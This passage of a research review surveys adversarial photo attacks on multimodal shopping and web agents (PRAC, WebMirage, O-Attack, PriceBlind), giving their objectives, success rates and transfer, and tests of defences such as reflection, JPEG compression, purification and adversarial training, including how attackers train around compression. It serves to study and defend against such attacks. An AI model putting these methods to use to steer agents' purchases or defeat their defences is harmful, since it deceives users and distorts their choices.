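Later work on other attacks also shows mixed results for extra checking and reasoning. *GhostEI-Bench* (2025), which tests phone agents against misleading content planted in their environment, found that reflection generally made agents less vulnerable. The benefit varied between models, and GPT-4o failed more often at its ordinary tasks when it used reflection. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) argues that longer chains of reasoning enlarge the attack surface, even when the developer hides them from users. Neither paper tested altered product photos, so the direct evidence on evaluators and tree search under this kind of attack is still a difference of roughly two dozen tasks between results with a clean evaluator and results with a deceived one.

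## Which agents are exposed, and which defences help

Two studies from 2026 retested Wu and colleagues' photo attacks on agents built from open models. These attacks seldom changed which item the agent picked. Both studies also introduced attacks that worked far more often because the researchers trained the photos for pages that change.

### Photos that work on a changing page

Seip and Hein built a mock shop that shows five items of clothing in a row. A user asks the agent to choose, say, the best T-shirt and buy it. The attacker controls one photo covering 6.7% of the page and can change each pixel value by at most 8 steps, but doesn't know where the photo will appear or which products will surround it. All five items suit the request, so even without an attack the agents picked the attacker's item 20.7% of the time. Their attack, PRAC, raised this to 83.7%, averaged over four open models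 and five system prompts.

PRAC acts on the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. The model divides the screenshot into small squares, and each square receives some of the attention. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the change to the photo that maximizes

E[ log( A(photo) / A(screenshot) ) ],

where A(photo) is the attention on the attacker's photo while the model writes its reasoning, and A(screenshot) is the attention on the whole page. The average E runs over all five positions and many sets of neighbouring products. Nothing in this objective refers to a particular position or element number, so the same photo can work wherever the shop puts it. On unaltered pages, the models already tended to pick the product that received the most attention. PRAC raised the photo's share from 6.4% to 21.2%.

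Much of the success comes from averaging over positions and neighbours. Seip and Hein also trained photos in the ordinary way, to make the model write a recommendation of the product. These photos had a success rate of 61.1%, which fell by about 80% without averaging over positions.

The CLIP attack of Wu and colleagues reached 19.7%, no better than an unaltered photo, and Seip and Hein conclude that CLIP-based images don't transfer to these models. But the retest put the older attack at a disadvantage. It allowed about half the original budget, and a false description might only call a shirt "well-designed" in a shop where every shirt already suited the request. The retest also did not try to make an unsuitable item look suitable, as the original attack did when it made a black phone appear white.

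Han and colleagues tested their method, WebMirage, with a budget of 16 and counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's item. Their 2,250 tasks covered 13 public websites and VisualWebArena's shop. They kept only tasks in which the agent chose a different item without an attack, so the baseline success rate was zero. WebMirage succeeded 91.9% of the time on average across four agent configurations, while an adapted version of the VisualWebArena-Adv attack succeeded 8.9% to 15.6% of the time.

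WebMirage rebuilds the page during training by moving the photo to another slot, changing the neighbouring items and renumbering the elements. The target output is always the number that the attacker's item has on that version of the page. Han and colleagues also traced which parts of the model's answer reach the browser and trained only on those. This shortened the target from 88 tokens to fewer than 10 on average and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

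The table compares the two attacks on pages used in training and on pages with new positions or neighbours. The ranges cover five open models.

| Type of site | WebMirage, training pages | WebMirage, new pages | Adapted older attack, training pages | Adapted older attack, new pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 90–98% | 85–95% | 11–17% | 0–3% |
| Accommodation | 92–97% | 88–93% | 11–20% | 0–6% |
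| Tutoring | 88–94% | 83–91% | 12–18% | 0–3% |
| Home services | 69–80% | 61–75% | 8–11% | 0% |

The home-service sites used smaller thumbnails, and requests there often depended on attributes such as a babysitter's experience, which a photo doesn't show.

The agents on public websites had no captioner, so Han and colleagues adapted the original attack by training the photo on a single screenshot to make the model's reasoning favour the attacker's item. The adapted attack's sharp drop in success on new pages mainly shows that a photo trained for one page rarely works on another.

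Once the agent had clicked the attacker's item, the attack usually ran to completion. On the public websites, one agent clicked the item in 90.0% of tasks and completed the purchase or booking in 86.9%. *AgentHijack* recorded far more failures between the model's text output and the real effect, but its commands were unrelated to the user's task, whereas the shopping agent was already going to buy a product.

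Both new attacks require the parameters of the agent's model or of a closely related model, and WebMirage also uses the agent's code. Han and colleagues swapped the photos inside their own browser instead of uploading them, so no website resized or compressed them.

### Transfer to related and unrelated models

Many companies build agents by fine-tuning an open model (training it further on their own data). An attacker can download the original model and hope that the fine-tuned version has the same weakness. Seip and Hein tested their photos on four fine-tuned models without adjusting the photos for them. On three, the selection success rate stayed within 2.6 percentage points of the original model's. On the fourth, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, it fell from 94% to 58% when the agent wrote out its reasoning and from 81% to 35% when it gave only an action. Even 35% is well above the baseline of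 about 20%.

WebMirage photos also worked on newer versions and close relatives of the attacked model, with success rates between 81.2% and 93.5%. On unrelated models, the rate dropped to between 4.5% and 23.8%. The photos still made every unrelated model more likely to click where the attacker wanted, but usually not by enough to change what the agent did.

An attacker who doesn't know which model a customer's agent uses can train one photo on several models. When Seip and Hein did this with three open models, the shared photo scored 5 to 24 points lower than photos trained separately for each model. It barely affected two small commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano. Seip and Hein chose these two because they are probably the closest in size to the open models, so the result is weak evidence about the larger models that companies use for their main agents.

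### Changed descriptions and changed choices

Altered photos can still mislead the large commercial models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three CLIP models to make each photo resemble a second, unrelated picture. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged the descriptions of the altered photo and the second picture similar enough.

A CLIP model processes an image in a series of layers. Earlier attacks matched only the last layer's output, while the new attack, O-Attack, matches the outputs of several late layers. To improve transfer further, it switches off random parts of the CLIP models during training and penalizes image changes that work better on some models than on others.

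With a budget of 16, O-Attack changed how GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 described images about four times in five. With a budget of 8, the rates were 52%, 40% and 53% respectively. More reasoning did not reliably protect models. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. O-Attack also succeeded 88.3% of the time on Qwen3-VL, a model family on which the older CLIP attack had failed to change the agent's choice. Photos altered using CLIP can therefore mislead these models, at least when the budget is larger and the attacker wants to change the description rather than make the agent prefer one shirt.

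Other studies support this. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) reports that perturbed images shifted GPT-4o's perception 65.8% of the time. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from the ordinary chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including a panda that all three companies' models described as a dog. These individual examples don't establish a success rate.

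A few experiments have tested whether such photos change a commercial model's choice. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) showed models a screenshot with one expensive and one cheap product and asked for the cheapest. Their attack, PriceBlind, used two open models to optimise the expensive item's photo to attract clicks. It also moved the photo's CLIP-style representation towards the average for 500 low-cost products. The price remained visible, but GPT-4o clicked the expensive item 41% of the time, compared with 2% without the attack.

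| Commercial model | What the test measured | Budget | With attack | Without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Description of the image | 16 | 77% | – |
| Claude 4.6 | Description of the image | 16 | 82% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 | Description of the image | 16 | 81% | – |
| GPT-4o | Choice between two products | 8 | 41% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Choice between two products | 8 | 39% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Choice between two products | 8 | 35% | 2% |
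| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Choice among five products | 8 | about 25% | 21–24% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Choice among five products | 8 | 18–19% | 21–24% |

PriceBlind was tested under easier conditions than PRAC. Its attacker knew the page layout, there was only one competing product, and the model made a single decision with no earlier steps. Qian and Kang themselves call the test a simplified benchmark. The three models tested are also old.

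Changing how a model describes an image does not always change what the agent does. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the CLIP attack made 38% of GPT-4o's own captions adversarial, but the agent reached the attacker's goal in only half as many tasks. Nie and colleagues showed each photo by itself, without the prices, titles and competing products of a shop page. Their results make an attack on a current commercial shopping agent plausible, but the success rate would probably be well below 80%.

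### Warning prompts and second checks

Wu and colleagues tested defences on the GPT-4o agent with an open captioner, against which the captioner attack had succeeded 31% of the time. Telling the model in a system prompt to trust images over conflicting text and ignore planted instructions did not help, nor did telling it to stop as soon as it detected a conflict. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the page text before the agent read it lowered the attack's success rate to 27.5%, or about seven fewer successful attacks in 200 tasks.

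Checking each image separately worked much better, reducing the captioner attack's success rate almost to zero. GPT-4o wrote its own caption for every image, which replaced the captioner's version if the two disagreed. This requires many extra model calls, since 70% of the pages in the study had more than ten images.

The check also relies on GPT-4o interpreting each image correctly. The CLIP attack corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's captions, so Wu and colleagues give that figure as the upper bound on the attack's success against this defence. The real rate may be closer to the 19% they measured on the agent that always used GPT-4o's captions. A stronger CLIP-based attack could raise both numbers.

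Seip and Hein tested two prompts against PRAC. One set up an instruction hierarchy by telling the model to give instructions in images less weight than the user's. The other asked the model to reconsider its choice. The table gives the selection success rate.

| Model | No defence | Instruction hierarchy | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 93% | 92% | 67% |
| GLM-4.6V | 83% | 79% | 82% |
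| Kimi-VL | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| EvoCUA | 75% | 68% | 62% |

The instruction hierarchy has little to act on because a PRAC photo contains no instruction. Reflection, in which the model reconsiders its choice, helped noticeably on two models, but the model still sees the same altered photo when it reconsiders.

Han and colleagues found similar gaps in defences designed for other attacks. WebSentinel, which looks for planted instructions in page text, reduced WebMirage's success rate from 91.9% to 86.5%. A check that compared image captions with the agent's interpretation reduced it only to 90.5%, although caption checks had worked well against the captioner attack. WebMirage can attract a click without changing what the photo appears to show, so the caption and the agent's interpretation may still agree.

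### Cleaning the image

Compression, blur and added noise can disrupt a perturbation, but they can also remove details the agent needs. Han and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on unattacked tasks. Before any defence was applied, this accuracy was 100% because they kept only tasks the agent could solve.

| Defence against WebMirage | Accuracy without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
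| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| Noise of up to 8 steps | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Noise of up to 16 steps | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Random element labels (retail tasks only) | 15.9% | 11.7% |

The random-label defence replaces simple labels such as "A" with new six-character codes at each step. It cut the attack success rate on the retail tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agents could hardly use the codes and failed most ordinary tasks. Han and colleagues suggest that training models to use such labels might restore accuracy, though nobody knows whether the defence would still work.

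JPEG compression was far more effective against PRAC. At quality 75, it cut the selection success rate to 19–28%, close to the baseline. Even the milder quality 90 cut it to 26% on Qwen3-VL. PRAC's smaller budget probably explains part of the difference. A shop that recompresses uploaded photos might disable an ordinary PRAC photo without meaning to.

However, an attacker who expects compression can train adversarial images for it. When Seip and Hein included JPEG compression in the training, the attack's success rate on compressed images recovered to 53% on Qwen3-VL and to between 32% and 45% on the other three models. Tests that use images trained without compression therefore overstate how much this defence helps.

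Diffusion purification cleans an image by adding noise and then using an image-generating model to remove it, which tends to restore the visible content without the attacker's pattern. Seip and Hein had dismissed this as too slow for interactive agents. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested it on similar shop pages with an agent built on Qwen3-VL.

The attacker could change pixel values by up to 64 steps. The changes were visible, but people still recognized the products. The attacker also optimized some of the photos to remain effective after compression and resizing. With purification, the agent still chose correctly on 85% of 60 attacked pages, but its accuracy on clean pages fell by 3 percentage points. Among simple transformations that lowered clean accuracy by no more than that, the best left the agent correct on only 40% of attacked pages.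 JPEG compression at the very low quality of 10 left it correct on 68% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points.

Purification still has practical problems with speed and small text. A shortened procedure cut the time to purify a shop page once from about 46 seconds to one second, but the reported setting combines four purified versions of each page. On questions about text in photographs, accuracy fell by 4 points when the agent voted over 20 versions and by 10.8 points when it averaged four. Shrinking the image to 256 by 256 pixels first, as some purifiers do, lowered accuracy by 35.7 points because much of the text became unreadable.

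The 85% result applies to an attacker who knows the agent's model but not the defence. Lin and colleagues say a usable purifier must also withstand attackers who know about it. JPEG compression did poorly against such attackers.

Qian and Kang found that image encoders trained to resist perturbations gave only partial protection against PriceBlind. Combining them with a verification step before the agent acts reduced the attack's success rate to below 10%, with some loss of accuracy on clean pages.

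### Training agents against attacks

Developers can also expose an agent to attacks during training and reward it for completing the user's task anyway. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* for agents that read both screenshots and accessibility trees. Their attacker inserts content into the page's code, so the same deception appears in both.

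In training, the agent first imitates a stronger model, then learns from examples of staying on the user's task without acknowledging the planted content. Finally, agent and attacker train against each other through reinforcement learning, so the attacks change as the agent improves. Liu and colleagues report that this training substantially lowers risk on unfamiliar tasks and doubles task completion efficiency.

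*AdvSim2Real* (2026) applies a similar idea to written instructions in a simulated web. It notes that attackers got past two earlier trained defences, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, by optimizing their text against them. Both training methods therefore use attackers that adapt.

Neither method trains on small pixel changes, so neither is evidence that an agent would resist PRAC or WebMirage. Seip and Hein call for adversarial training of the open models, which could also protect the agents that other companies build on them. This training would require a lot of compute with full-strength images, since a single PRAC photo takes 3,000 optimization steps.

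### Permissions and confirmation

Developers can limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do. An agent without a terminal can't run an attacker's system command, and one without access to email can't send the user's messages to a stranger. If an agent needs such tools, the software can require the user's approval before a risky action.

These measures offer much less protection against a manipulated purchase. WebGuard, which assesses the risk of an action before the browser carries it out, left WebMirage's success rate unchanged at 91.9%. The action it had to assess was a click on a product, which is a normal part of shopping. Restricting the agent to trusted websites doesn't help either if the attacker is a seller on one of them.

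A shop could screen product photos with an AI model, but the screening model may be vulnerable too. In tests by Nie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of violent, sexual and other unsafe images without perturbations, but only 9.1% with them.

Asking the user to confirm a purchase is most useful when the mistake is easy to see. Someone who asked for the cheapest coffee machine may notice a price of $499, and ordinary software could compare the listed prices without looking at the photos. In the PRAC shop, however, the user asked for a good T-shirt, and the confirmation screen would show one that fits the request. The user would have little reason to reject it, even if the agent would have chosen a different shirt without the attack.
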